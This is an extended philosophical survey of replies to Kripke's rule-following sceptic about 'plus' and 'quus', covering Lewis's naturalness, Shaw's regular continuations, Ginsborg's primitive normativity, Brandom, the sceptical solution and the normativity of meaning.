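Boghossian doubts that the proposal extends to arithmetic. In a 2015 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that matter to similarity and laws. This objection concerns the extensionality condition, because naturalness cannot select addition if it does not rank functions.

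The difficulty is clearer if we give quaddition a partner, as Goodman did for "grue". Let *skaddition* be the function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and gives their sum otherwise. People who had words only for quaddition and skaddition could define addition as the function that agrees with quaddition when both numbers are below 57 and with skaddition otherwise. In their vocabulary, addition would be more complex than quaddition because its definition needs a disjunction. Lewis could appeal to physics to justify describing things as "green" rather than "grue", but numbers have no physical properties that could change at 57.

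Lewis might reply that he is comparing acts of adding with acts of quadding, which do belong to the physical world. But people add by pushing marbles together, writing in columns and pressing keys, and these acts have little in common except that they lead to sums. A better reply is that physics uses addition. The charge of two particles together is the sum of their charges, and no known law uses quaddition. This gives addition some claim to be natural in Lewis's original sense, but the reply doesn't apply to functions that mathematicians study and physicists never use.

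One could also rank functions by how simply they follow from something basic in arithmetic. If *y*′ is the next number after *y*, two equations define addition:

x + 0 = x
x + y′ = (x + y)′

Quaddition needs these equations and a further clause about 57. The ranking is plausible, but it relies on a second kind of naturalness, which treats "the next number" as basic instead of charge and mass. Lewis would have to explain why both kinds help determine what people mean. He would also need a clearer measure of naturalness. According to *Less than perfectly natural properties*, a note on his metaphysics, he gave three different accounts of what makes one property more natural than another, none longer than two sentences. The account he gave most often ranks properties by the length of their definitions in perfectly natural terms.

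### Shaw's regular continuations

James Shaw keeps Lewis's solution without the metaphysics. In his book *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023) and a 2024 paper, he starts from a *core* of answers that a speaker has given in good circumstances, ending, say, with 56 + 56 = 112. She could continue with 57 + 56 = 113 and 57 + 57 = 114, or answer "5" to both sums. The first continuation is more regular and uniform, and Shaw holds that this is part of what makes it true that she meant addition.

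Shaw uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses. He objects to Lewis that in ordinary practice nobody defends or withdraws a claim about what someone means because of how natural a property is. Surfaces look green for many different physical reasons, so green may be a rather unnatural property, but learning this would not make us doubt that people mean green by "green". Shaw's version also avoids Boghossian's objection, because a series of answers can be regular in the ordinary sense whether or not its subject is physical.

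The ordinary notion of regularity may not be independent of rules. Oskari Kuusela raises this problem in the *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues 2025). Wittgenstein describes a pupil who learns to "add 2" and, on reaching 1000, writes 1004, 1008 and 1012. When his teacher objects, the pupil might say that he went on in the same way. Kuusela takes Wittgenstein's point to be that what counts as "the same" depends on the rule, so sameness cannot justify following the rule in one way rather than another.

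Shaw can agree that talk of sameness would not persuade the pupil. He is explaining what meaning consists in, and the explanation could be right even if some people failed to see which series was regular. He adds that the sceptic, who takes the present meanings of words for granted, has to let him use "regular" as we all do. This is a fair reply to the sceptic. But if Kuusela is right that we cannot understand regularity without already understanding what it is to follow a rule, Shaw has not given a reductive theory of meaning.

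### What the speaker knows and what reasons she has

Kripke's second complaint about simplicity, which Wright shares, is that a speaker who knows that "125" fits what she meant by "plus" has not looked for the simplest explanation of her earlier answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis will face the same objection, since speakers do not work out what they mean from facts about naturalness either. The objection belongs with the justification formulation and is close to Guardo's simpler version.

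Lewis does not claim that speakers make any such inference. As with pain, a speaker could know that she means addition without knowing that naturalness has anything to do with it. The encyclopedia's further question, where a speaker's authority about her own meaning comes from if the structure of the world helps to settle it, is harder to answer. We normally accept what she tells us about her meaning unless we have a special reason for doubt, but she has no such authority about the structure of the world.

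Miller raises a similar problem for Shaw in the symposium, starting from Wright's puzzle about how speakers can have effortless authority about a state that must fit what they go on to do. If our judgments about which continuation is most regular also combine effortless authority with this need to fit later behavior, Shaw has only moved the puzzle to those judgments. If they don't, it is unclear what they have to do with meaning as we ordinarily understand it.

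Shaw replies that regularity was supposed to solve the problems of finitude and error, and that authority needs a separate explanation. He imagines a child who can use the word "even" and is now learning to say what she means by it. If she calls 66 even but consistently denies that "even", as she means it, applies to 66, she has not yet learned what "mean" means. Learning this involves making what she says about her meaning match how she uses the word. After that, her statements about what she means will normally be true, although she consults nothing before making them.

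This accounts for the speaker's authority better than Millikan's similar reply did, because it explains how she comes to have that authority. Lewis could adopt this account as well. But it does not give the speaker a reason for saying "125", and Carla Merino-Rajme's objection to Lewis seems to concern such reasons. In a 2015 paper, Merino-Rajme argued that his proposal fails the normativity condition even if it meets the extensionality condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups her with philosophers who take the normativity condition to demand an internalist justification, so hers is an objection from the justification formulation.

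If the demand is legitimate, Lewis would struggle to meet it, because he says that the decisive constraint concerns the content, "not the thinker". When the speaker asks herself why she should say "125" and not "5", everything she can find in her own mind may fit both answers, and she has probably never thought about the constraint that decides between them. Lewis could deny that speakers need this kind of justification. Wright's discussion of "red" supports that reply, since it suggests that nobody has one in basic cases.

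Shaw seems better off, because a speaker can notice regularity. "I'm doing the same as before" is a reason she might actually give. But Ginsborg asks in the symposium how the speaker can rule out that she meant to continue in the most *quuniform* way, which means continuing uniformly for numbers below 57 and otherwise saying "5". Shaw answers that a speaker who doubts whether she meant addition must doubt one of two things:

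- that addition is the most regular continuation of her past answers;
- that meaning depends on regular continuation in the way he describes.

She can doubt the first only by distrusting her memory or an elementary judgment about a series of numbers, and neither doubt is specifically about meaning. He thinks she can doubt the second only by doubting that she knows what she now means by "meaning", which is close to assuming the sceptic's conclusion.

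The second part of this answer is too quick, since someone can know what "meaning" means and still wonder whether a philosopher has explained it correctly. But one of Shaw's examples supports him. Suppose you learn that a brain injury has made you confuse "+" with "×", even in memory, and that your past answers to "+" questions were products. You would probably conclude that you used to mean multiplication by "+", and that the answer that fits your past meaning is 3,876. So people do sometimes use the pattern of their past answers as a reason for a claim about what they meant.

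But the example concerns past meaning. Shaw agrees with Wittgenstein that a speaker often needs no justification for what she says now, so he too rejects the internalist demand. Ginsborg also thinks the speaker needs no justification, but for a different reason. In her view, "125" is the right way to continue from the earlier answers whatever the speaker meant by them, and we understand sameness only because we can already recognise how a pattern *ought* to continue.

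Shaw would rather do without this "ought", and he does not think that phrasing the sceptic's question in terms of obligation adds anything to it. What a speaker ought to say, all things considered, may have nothing to do with meaning, since the best reply to "68 + 57?" might be "42" if it is an old joke between friends. And Shaw thinks that asking what she ought to say to give the value of "68 + 57" as she meant it is simply asking what that value is.

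## Views that do not reduce meaning

The theories discussed so far try to explain what makes it true that a speaker means addition by appealing to something other than meaning, such as her dispositions, the history of her brain mechanisms or the naturalness of the function. Some philosophers who think this approach is hopeless hold that her meaning addition is a basic fact about her. Others explain meaning in terms of norms, which they regard as more basic than meaning but beyond what natural science could describe. Kripke, speaking for Wittgenstein, accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for and tries to show that people can go on talking about meaning without one.

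### Meaning as a basic fact

Non-reductionists hold that there are facts about what people mean, but that nobody can explain these facts without appealing to meaning. They can still accept that two people who were alike in every other respect, including their surroundings and their past, would mean the same by their words. They deny only that describing those other respects would tell us what it is to mean something.

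Boghossian defends a stronger version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2015 that if people mean anything definite, the other facts about them do not determine what they mean, because their dispositions do not cover every case. This seems to imply that two people could give the same answers to every question and accept the same corrections, even though one meant addition and the other meant a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for either to consider. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to prefer the weaker version.

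The sceptic asks which fact makes it true that a speaker means addition and not quaddition. On either version, the non-reductionist answers that it is the fact that she means addition. This answer immediately meets the extensionality condition, since anyone who means addition means a function whose value for 68 and 57 is 125.

Kripke discusses this answer in only a few pages. He admits that it "may in a sense be irrefutable", but he calls it desperate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he makes two complaints. One is that the state is "completely mysterious", since a speaker is fairly sure she is in it, but not because of any feeling. The other is that he cannot conceive of a finite state that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way when applying it to new cases.

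Several critics think these complaints assume what they should prove. Colin McGinn objects that the sceptic needs the premise that facts about meaning must be reducible, but never defends it. He adds that Kripke was content with a non-reductionist view of meaning in an earlier book, *Naming and Necessity*. Boghossian thinks Kripke would have to show that properties like meaning addition are inherently strange, which he doesn't do. But Boghossian sympathises with non-reductionism only about thoughts. He finds it implausible that the meaning of *words* could be a basic fact.

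The critics are right that "mysterious" is a weak objection on its own. Any basic fact lacks an explanation in other terms, and physicists do not give up electric charge for that reason. But physicists can say in detail what charge does, and a non-reductionist should likewise be able to say how meaning addition by "plus" is connected with what people do when they add. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, thinks the view fails to explain this connection. What a speaker means seems to bear on what she *will* say as well as what she should say. If meaning addition were a primitive state with no tie to her dispositions, it would be puzzling that people in that state so regularly answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57.

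### Understanding without interpretation

John McDowell rejects the assumption behind Kripke's complaint about new cases. The sceptic treats whatever is in a speaker's mind like a signpost, which directs people only if they interpret it in a certain way. The instruction about marbles fits this model because the sceptic could always reinterpret it. McDowell thinks the resulting regress of interpretations shows what is wrong with the model, and that understanding a word does not require interpreting it.

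Intentions show why this view is attractive. The encyclopedia's example is someone who intends to see a performance of Sartre's *No Exit* on Wednesday. If she stays home to grade logic exams, she hasn't done what she intended. We need no interpretation to connect her intention with the theatre, because being an intention to see that play is what makes it the intention it is. McDowell can likewise say that a speaker's understanding of "plus" already concerns addition, so nothing further has to connect it with 68 + 57.

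McDowell therefore thinks the sceptic's problem needs no solution, because it disappears once we give up the picture that produced it. Barry Stroud similarly holds that the sceptic makes a demand nobody could satisfy. The sceptic wants facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, and rules she could use to work out what it is correct to say given those facts. But she could use the rules only if she understood them.

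The claim that understanding is not interpretation is a good reply to anyone who asks what the speaker consults. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can put the question without mentioning instructions, by asking what makes it possible for a word to have a standard of correct use. McDowell suspects that this question seems urgent only to people who still think of understanding as interpretation. That is too quick, because someone can reject that view and still wonder what understanding a word depends on.

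Claudine Verheggen thinks a non-reductionist can satisfy some of this curiosity. She develops an argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson known as *triangulation*, after the triangle formed by two people and an object that both respond to. Verheggen argues that words have standards of correctness only if the speaker is aware that she could be mistaken, and that a speaker gets this awareness only from talking with another person about the world they share. The two people need not mean the same things by their words, so this requirement is weaker than requiring a speaker to share a community's meanings.

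This is a substantial claim about what meaning requires, but it does not explain why two people who have talked only about small sums mean addition by "plus" and not quaddition. Verheggen thinks no such explanation is possible. In her view, triangulation shows that reductive theories are hopeless, because we cannot describe how standards arise without assuming that the speakers are already committed to them.

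### Wright's best judgment and Miller's intention

Crispin Wright agrees that meaning is irreducible but thinks philosophers should not give up on explaining it too soon. To explain speakers' effortless authority about what they mean, he starts with intention, which he considers relevantly similar to meaning. He suggests that a person's best judgment about what she intends determines what she intends. Likewise, on his view, if a speaker judges in good conditions that she means addition, her judgment is part of what makes it true that she does. Ordinary judgments, by contrast, are true because they match something that was already so. Wright's view explains the speaker's authority because there is no independent fact about her meaning that her judgment could get wrong.

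The proposal does less to explain how meaning applies to new cases. The judgment "I mean addition" covers 68 + 57 only if it is about addition, and the sceptic can ask why it is not about quaddition. Wright takes the idea of judgment as primitive, so he doesn't try to say what gives judgments their content. He might instead have the speaker judge each case as it comes up, deciding that "125" fits what she meant. But then nothing seems to settle whether an answer fits until she has judged it.

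Alexander Miller's *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* treats the content of an intention as primitive. According to Miller, to mean addition by "plus" is to intend to exercise one's ability to use the word in accordance with the standard for addition. Nothing more basic makes this intention concern addition rather than quaddition. Because it concerns addition, it extends to sums the speaker has never considered.

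Miller's account has an advantage over a bare primitive state because it ties meaning to an ability. People get this ability from training, which works because human beings react to it in similar ways. A pupil who has seen a few dozen sums usually goes on to others as his teacher would. Miller can therefore explain why people who mean addition tend to say "125", and why they sometimes don't. If the man who always forgets to carry intends to use "plus" by the standard for addition, he is exercising a defective ability, and "28" is a mistake by that standard. But another man with the same habits might intend to conform to the function that ignores carrying. Miller's account allows for both men but doesn't explain what the difference between them consists in.

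Boghossian begins his 2025 review of Miller's book with a model of the ordinary notion of rule-following that Kripke was working with. On this model, anyone who follows a rule of the form "If C, do A!" has accepted or "internalized" it. Miller's primitive intention is a natural candidate for this acceptance. Because addition is part of its content, the sceptic cannot say that it fits quaddition equally well. The sceptic can only object that a state with such a content is what he wanted explained, and Miller would agree that he cannot explain it in other terms. Miller addresses the separate question of how such a state leads to a particular answer by claiming that people apply rules without any intermediate step.

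Miller also thinks that philosophy cannot explain training, practice and custom without using the idea of meaning. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, is more hopeful. He imagines creatures like us who do not yet follow rules but who act together for shared goals and teach their young. Like many animals, they can become sensitive to a pattern, such as the redness of ripe fruit. Because they act together, they come to treat the pattern as something they are all attending to. Because they learn from one another, they come to assume that when two of them classify a thing differently, at least one has made a mistake. Pettit argues that such creatures would very probably come to follow rules, including rules they could not define.

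Miller has suggested that an earlier version of this story may be circular because the creatures would already have to follow rules. The story may also be limited in scope. It explains why people treat disagreement as a sign of error, but the creatures would never disagree about sums too long for any of them to work out.

### How a child continues a series

Pettit's creatures learn from others how to go on, and so does the child in Ginsborg's main example. Ginsborg uses the example to question a step in Kripke's argument that she thinks his critics have overlooked. On page 11, Kripke says he is confident that he should answer "125" because he is confident that this answer accords with what he meant. So on his view, a speaker must know what she meant before she can tell how to go on. Ginsborg holds instead that a speaker can see that "125" is the right thing to say after her earlier answers,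 whatever she meant by them, and that she means addition partly because she can see this.

Suppose a child has just learned to count by twos. She recites the numbers up to 40 and then says "42" without hesitating. Someone asks her why she didn't say "43". If she learned the series by solving addition problems, she can reply that she was adding two, and that 40 and two make 42. But she may have learned it the way children learn to count by ones, by copying others and responding to their corrections. Then she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" The suggestion that she should have said "43" will still puzzle her, and she may insist that 42 "comes next" or "belongs" after 40.

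Ginsborg takes the child's insistence at face value. The child thinks that "42" is what she ought to say, given what she has said so far, and her thinking so does not depend on having grasped a rule that requires it. Ginsborg calls this kind of "ought" *primitive normativity*. She borrows the idea from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty, on which a person who finds something beautiful thinks that everyone ought to respond to it as she does, although she has no rule from which this follows.

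In *Going on as one ought*, Ginsborg (2020) finds the same "ought" in Wittgenstein. When the pupil who is learning to add 2 writes "1004" after "1000", his teacher tells him to look at how he began the series rather than to think about what "+2" means. Wittgenstein also writes about what a learner should do in activities that don't involve language, such as continuing a row of dots and dashes or clapping whenever someone else claps.

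To show what this awareness adds, Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot. A trainer can teach a parrot to say "green" by showing it green objects that all happen to be opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will then say "green" when it sees a green apple, because it naturally generalises that way. Ginsborg thinks that children have similar natural tendencies, and that these explain why the child says "42", not her sense of what is appropriate. Unlike the parrot, though, the child also takes her response to be appropriate. If she were no different from the parrot, Ginsborg argues, it would be hard to see how practice at sorting green things could help her acquire the concept *green*. And if she needed the concept before she could sort them, she could not acquire it through sorting.

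On Ginsborg's account, a speaker means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and, in doing so, takes her answer to be appropriate to her earlier uses of the word. If she forgets to carry and answers "115" to 68 + 57, she has not said what she was disposed to regard as appropriate, so we can call her answer a mistake. Salt that fails to dissolve in water already saturated with salt also fails to do what it is disposed to do, but it has not made a mistake, because it does not regard anything as appropriate.

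Ginsborg's way of meeting the normativity condition is modest. She accepts that people may have good reason to use a word incorrectly, so the bookkeeper who lies to the burglar is not a counterexample to her view. She claims only that a theory of meaning must allow for mistakes, and that a theory based on dispositions can't do so unless the speaker regards some answers as appropriate.

New cases are harder for her account, because the disposition still determines which function the speaker means. Ginsborg acknowledges that she assumes the problems of finitude and error can be solved. Suppose Kripke's man who forgets to carry says "28" and takes this answer to fit his earlier ones. If those dispositions determine what he means, he means the function that ignores carrying, as he does on the simple dispositional theory. If he is also disposed to regard "38" as appropriate, "28" may be a mistake,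 but we then need a way to choose between his dispositions, just as Warren did.

Ginsborg does not use the primitive "ought" to make this choice, even though it favours "125" whatever anyone is disposed to say. She considers a speaker who has come to mean quaddition without realising it, and who has so far added only numbers below 57. For this speaker, "5" is the correct answer to 68 + 57 because it accords with what she means, but "125" is still what she ought to say in light of her earlier answers. How a speaker ought to use a word can therefore differ from the use that accords with what she means by it.

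It is also unclear who decides what the primitive "ought" requires. Another child might continue the series with "43" and feel just as sure that it belonged there. Ginsborg replies that we know that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and that the mere possibility of a conflicting intuition gives us no reason to doubt this. She applies the same reasoning to a harder case, in which a child continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126 and 128. The whole series consists of the numbers on either side of the primes 3, 7, 31 and 127, each of which is one less than a power of two. The child may be a genius, but in Ginsborg's view she owes us an explanation of why 30 comes next, whereas a child who said "10" would not. This describes well how we would treat the two children, but it does not answer the child who prefers 43, because she could defend her answer in the same words.

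The sceptic might also ask what makes the speaker's thought that her answer is "appropriate" a thought about appropriateness. Ginsborg replies that this concept is a special case because grasping it, unlike grasping "green" or "plus", does not involve going on from earlier uses of a word. She admits that her theory takes at least this one attitude for granted and so reduces meaning only partly.

### Brandom, and norms that fit several interpretations

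The American philosopher Robert Brandom also explains meaning through norms, but he thinks people create these norms by the way they treat one another. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he explains what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of what it commits her to and what would entitle her to make it. If a woman says that her car is red, others will treat her as committed to its being coloured, and they may ask what entitles her to call it red. Brandom wants to describe these commitments and entitlements without using the idea of meaning, though he does not try to do so in purely natural terms. Ginsborg's "ought" is meant to be more basic than Brandom's norms, because someone can regard a response as appropriate before she has any idea of reasons, entitlements or commitments.

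The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to both views. A pattern of norms described without mentioning meaning fits more than one interpretation. Suppose that a community treats everyone who writes "68 + 57" as committed to "125", and has a similar norm for every other pair of numerals. We would naturally take "68" to stand for 68 and "+" to stand for addition. But we could instead take each numeral to stand for a power of two, so that "68" stands for 2⁶⁸, and take "+" to stand for multiplication. Since 2⁶⁸ × 2⁵⁷ = 2¹²⁵, the community's norms for writing these signs would be the same under both interpretations.

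Brandom can reply that norms also connect signs with things, such as the norm that entitles someone who has counted 68 marbles to say "68". This norm rules out the interpretation in powers of two. Ginsborg can reply that Kripke's sceptic questions only "plus" and lets the speaker take the meanings of the numerals for granted.

The original objection then applies again. Nobody has ever treated anyone as committed to an answer about numbers too long to write down, so the attitudes people have actually taken fit both a norm for addition and a norm for some function like quaddition. Brandom could say that people *would* treat one another as committed to the sum, but then he would be relying on dispositions, with the problems they bring. He could say instead that the norm covers these cases whether or not anyone would enforce it, but then he needs something that puts the norm in force there, and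 people's attitudes towards one another do not seem to extend to those cases.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

Perhaps people can mean something by their words even if no fact about them or their communities determines how those words should be applied in every case. Kripke attributes this response to Wittgenstein and calls it a *sceptical solution*. A *straight solution* would instead find the fact that the sceptic says is missing.

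George Wilson distinguishes two conclusions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The *basic* sceptical conclusion is that no fact about a speaker constitutes her meaning one thing rather than another, and the *radical* conclusion is that nobody means anything. In his solution, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but avoids the radical one, which would make the sceptic's own words meaningless. He can avoid it because it follows only if we also assume *classical realism*, the view that a sentence gets its meaning from the fact that would make it true. On that view, "Jones means addition by 'plus'" requires a corresponding fact about Jones.

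The sceptical solution replaces the search for this fact with the questions of when people may say that Jones means addition and what use it is to them to say so. They may say it when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his wrong answers look like slips in a procedure he shares with them. The man who says that 19 + 19 is 28 might pass this test. A man who said that 68 + 57 is 5 would be less likely to pass, and if he gave many such answers, people would stop saying that he meant addition.

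The practice is useful because people depend on one another's answers. A customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" relies on him to count as she does. If she judges that he means five by "five", she expects him to keep counting that way, and she can shop elsewhere if he doesn't.

The speaker who answers "125" needs no further justification. She says what she is inclined to say, and in this sense Kripke accepts that she follows the rule blindly. Other people can then agree with her or correct her. Kripke thinks this is why we cannot make sense of rule-following for a person considered in isolation. If a Robinson Crusoe had been alone since birth, whatever answer seemed right to him would count as right, because nobody else could disagree. There would then be no difference between his following a rule and his thinking that he was following one.

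Kripke treats people's agreement as a brute fact that makes the practice possible, not as what meaning consists in. He does not claim that the right answer is whatever most people are disposed to say. That would be a straight solution that replaced a fact about the speaker with a fact about the community, and a cow would count as a horse whenever enough people mistook it for one.

Simon Blackburn doubts that the community makes as much difference as Kripke thinks. A community's dispositions are finite too, and whatever seems right to the whole community will count as right if nobody outside it can object. If this difficulty prevents Crusoe, alone on his island, from following rules, it should prevent everyone from following them. Blackburn adds that Crusoe can interact with his past self, for instance by returning to signs he made earlier. If Crusoe corrected last month's tally of coconuts,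 he would seem to know the difference between being right and thinking he was right.

According to the sceptical solution, nothing about a speaker or her community settles in advance what "plus" requires for a sum that nobody has done. Arithmetically, 68 + 57 is still 125, but no fact linked her word with addition before the question came up. Its defenders therefore reject the demand for a fact that settles new cases, and observe instead that people mostly agree when such cases come up.

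### Whether denying facts about meaning is coherent

If no facts make it true that Jones means addition, one has to explain what people are doing when they say that he does. Miller (2024) notes in *What Is the Sceptical Solution?* that many commentators have taken Kripke's solution to resemble *non-factualism* in other areas. A non-factualist about meaning holds that "Jones means addition" is not an attempt to state a fact. The sentence might instead serve to welcome him into the community of people who can do sums. An *error theorist* holds that such sentences are attempts to state facts, but that they are all false. Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller have each argued that both views are incoherent.

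An error theorist about meaning could follow the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that moral judgments are all false but that some are worth keeping because they help people cooperate. The error theorist could likewise recommend a norm, such as "Say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with ours." But complying with a norm means doing what it requires, and the error theorist has already said that there are no facts about what rules require. He therefore cannot say that anyone complies with his norm or benefits from doing so.

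Non-factualism faces a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with "Let's write a fugue!", which expresses a plan and doesn't state a fact. A speaker, Glenn, can still say this correctly only under certain conditions, presumably when he plans to write a fugue. But the sceptic can suggest a different condition, which requires Glenn to plan a fugue if he speaks before a certain date and a novel if he speaks later. If Glenn's sentence has a definite use, something must rule out this second condition. The same is true of "Jones means addition". The non-factualist says that this sentence has a use other than stating facts, but she needs a fact to determine which use it has, and she has denied that there are any such facts.

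Allan Gibbard faces a version of this charge because he explains claims about what people ought to do as expressions of plans. Hattiangadi objects that we can explain a claim through the state of mind it expresses only if we can already explain what gives that state its content. Gibbard replies by comparing meaning with goodness. Suppose that being good consists in being pleasurable. Then goodness consists in a natural property, which we can explain naturalistically. But the claim that goodness consists in pleasure is an ethical claim, and we may still explain it as the expression of an attitude. Likewise, meaning addition by a word might consist in some natural property of the speaker, but the claim that it does would not itself be naturalistic.

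Gibbard's reply removes the contradiction, because he no longer denies that meaning addition consists in something. But it makes him dependent on the theories that Kripke attacked. He needs a natural property that people who mean addition have and people who mean quaddition lack, and the problems of finitude and error make such a property difficult to find.

A defender of Kripke's solution could instead apply it to itself. If asked what makes a particular condition the right one for saying "Jones means addition", she could reply that people also agree about when to say *that*, and that no further fact is needed. This reply is consistent, and it fits Kripke's view that explanation ends with agreement. But she can then call her account of the practice correct only in the sense that people are inclined to accept it. Her critics will regard that as giving up the account, while she may think she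 is no worse off than anyone who makes a claim about anything.

Wilson thinks Kripke's Wittgenstein never denied that there are facts about meaning. On his reading, the sceptic's argument refutes only the classical realist's conception of these facts, on which a speaker or community must first single out a property and then adopt it as the standard for a word. Wilson argues that nobody can single out a property in the required way without already having language. He concludes that no standard for a word is in place before people use it, and that what we mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". On this view, "Jones means addition" can state a fact, so the charge of incoherence does not apply.

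This is plausible for many words. In 2006, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and it would be odd to insist that earlier uses of the word had already settled the matter. It is less plausible for "plus". When someone works out 68 + 57 for the first time, she does not seem to be helping to decide what her word meant. Michael Kremer has objected that Wilson's view may amount to a form of subjectivism, presumably because later speakers could make an answer right just by coming to accept it. Verheggen denies that anything considered in itself, including ordinary features of the world, can fix a standard of correctness, so she thinks that Wilson has rejected too little.

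Miller has argued that Wilson's view is open to the sceptical challenge it was supposed to avoid, and the example of addition shows why this is a serious worry. A speaker gives more answers over time, but the longer record still fits functions that differ from addition only for larger numbers. Wilson has to explain how these answers settle cases that nobody has reached, because if they don't, "plus" does not stand for addition and never will.

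## Whether anything is missing once the right function is fixed

Ordinary speakers are a problem for a reductive theory because they die, get tired and forget to carry when they add, so their dispositions fit several functions or pick out the wrong one. Considering a speaker without these limitations makes it easier to see whether Kripke's normativity condition requires anything beyond the right function.

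### The perfect adder

Suppose a woman has unlimited memory, patience and time. Scientists can describe, without mentioning meaning, a state of hers that would lead her to the sum of any two numbers at any time, and she never makes a mistake. Such a person may be impossible, but that doesn't matter here, because the example isn't meant to show what we would say if we had enormous brains.

Reaching the right total is not enough for meaning. If you put 68 marbles in an empty bowl and then add 57 more, it will hold 125, and a bowl of unlimited size would always hold the right number, but a bowl doesn't mean anything. So suppose the perfect adder also does everything else that ordinary people do with "plus". She splits bills, corrects children who say "5", and counts out marbles if anyone challenges her.

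Wikforss and Horwich would find nothing normative missing. If a speaker means addition by "plus", then "125" is the true answer to "68 plus 57" and "5" is false. What she should say follows from this, her aims, and general norms about truth. Millikan would first ask about the speaker's history, because a perfect adder who formed by chance would have no biological purposes. Given a suitable history, Millikan would agree that nothing is missing.

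On the obligation formulation, something is still missing once the right function is fixed. Kripke thinks that even a complete set of facts about what she *would* answer does not imply that she *should* answer "125". Simon Blackburn is more hopeful than Kripke that dispositions can single out the right function, but he agrees with him on this point. In a passage Boghossian quotes, Blackburn says that dispositions cannot explain what it is to be "faithful to a previous rule".

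Being faithful to a rule could simply mean using a word with the same meaning as before, which is how Colin McGinn understood the normativity condition. Boghossian objects that even the crudest dispositional theory meets this condition, since it can compare the speaker's earlier and later dispositions. The perfect adder's dispositions never change, so on this reading the perfect adder is faithful to the rule.

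Boghossian suggested in 1989 that a good theory must not only pick out the right set of answers but also show why that set is the *standard* for her answers. The bowl illustrates the difference, because its contents always match the sum, but the sum is not the standard for them.

The perfect adder helps to show why this demand is reasonable. Simple dispositionalism assigns her the right function, but only because she never goes wrong. If she hit her head tomorrow and started to answer "5", her new answers could not count as mistakes on this theory. So a theory can match every answer she is disposed to give today without explaining what would make an answer wrong. To explain that, it might need only a better account of which dispositions matter and why, as Guardo's privilege argument requires. We have no reason yet to think that it would need an "ought".

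Those who favour the justification formulation will ask how the perfect adder can justify her answer. She can go through the steps of her calculation, but she runs out of reasons where everyone else does. Boghossian thinks we understand reasonably well how grasping a meaning can justify the use of words in one special case, when the speaker relies on an explicit definition. Someone may accept "All squares are four-sided figures" because it follows from her definition of a square. The perfect adder could likewise derive "125" from the two equations that define addition, but she would have no definition for "the next number". Her dispositions to answer infinitely many other questions don't help either, since she doesn't consult them.

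If a speaker needs a reason that she is aware of, the perfect adder still lacks one for her most basic steps. But being in a primitive state of meaning addition would not give her one either, and Boghossian accepts that the problem arises for every account of meaning.

### Whether the two conditions are independent

Whether the normativity condition adds anything to the extensionality condition therefore depends on what it requires. If "she should answer '125'" only means that "125" is correct, the normativity condition restates the extensionality condition. A theory that explained what makes sums the standard for her answers would meet both conditions.

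If the "should" is a real obligation, the condition is independent but may be mistaken. Both the perfect adder and the bookkeeper can lie to a burglar, and we can explain what each ought to say without semantic obligations. To settle this dispute, normativists would need a clearer case of a purely semantic fault than Verheggen's speaker who calls green grass "red".

The demand for a reason is also independent of the demand for the right function, since a theory can meet either one without the other. The perfect adder shows that a theory might fix the right function without giving the speaker a reason. The theory that correct use is whatever the community agrees on has the opposite problem. Boghossian grants that other people's agreement, provided they have not colluded, usually gives someone a reason to accept a judgment, but the theory still gets extensions wrong, as the horsey-looking cow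 showed.

More facts about the perfect adder would not settle whether she needs a reason, but a better understanding of simple judgments, such as calling a tomato "red", would help. If Wright is correct that these judgments can be rational even though the speaker has not derived them from anything, her basic steps can be rational too.

Kripke says that his other objections, from finitude and error, "boil down" to normativity. That is true only if normativity is the same thing as correctness, since neither objection has anything to do with whether a speaker can give a reason or has an obligation.

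### Concepts and what they are about

Suppose the normativists are right that nobody fully grasps the concept of meaning without accepting that an "ought" follows from it. Meaning addition could still be a natural fact, because a concept can be normative in this way even if the thing it is a concept of is not.

People thought and talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew chemistry, and they could not have discovered that water is H₂O by reflecting on their concept of it. Even so, if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. *2d reductio* (2019), in setting out Kripke's own view of such cases, distinguishes how we can come to know a truth from whether it holds in all possible circumstances. To analyse the concept of water is to say what someone has to grasp in order to think about water, whereas finding out what water consists in requires investigating the stuff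 itself.

This distinction underlies Boghossian's point against Kripke that the normativity of meaning could rule out, at most, a reduction by conceptual analysis. He also thinks that even such an analysis might survive if a speaker's ideal answers provide a standard for her actual ones. The perfect adder is an awkward case for this second reply, because her actual answers are already ideal, yet "5" would still be a wrong answer for her to give. The dispositionalist would have to compare her present answers with those she would give after an injury. The point about conceptual analysis is more important because it does not depend on the success of any particular theory.

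Gibbard builds the same distinction into his own theory. Suppose an English speaker says that Pierre's sentence "C'est un chien" means that it's a dog. In his reply to his commentators, Gibbard says that the state of affairs she describes is natural but her thought about it is normative, because it concerns which sentences to accept if one is Pierre. On this view, facts can be described in normative ways, but there are no peculiarly normative facts.

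Some of the disagreement about whether meaning is a natural property may be terminological. Gibbard finds one property that falls under two concepts, while Horwich prefers to speak of two properties, one of which constitutes the other. In *Obligations of Meaning* (2022), Horwich suspects that nothing of substance depends on this choice. Someone who follows his usage can say that meaning addition and having a certain disposition are different properties without implying that meaning is anything beyond the natural.

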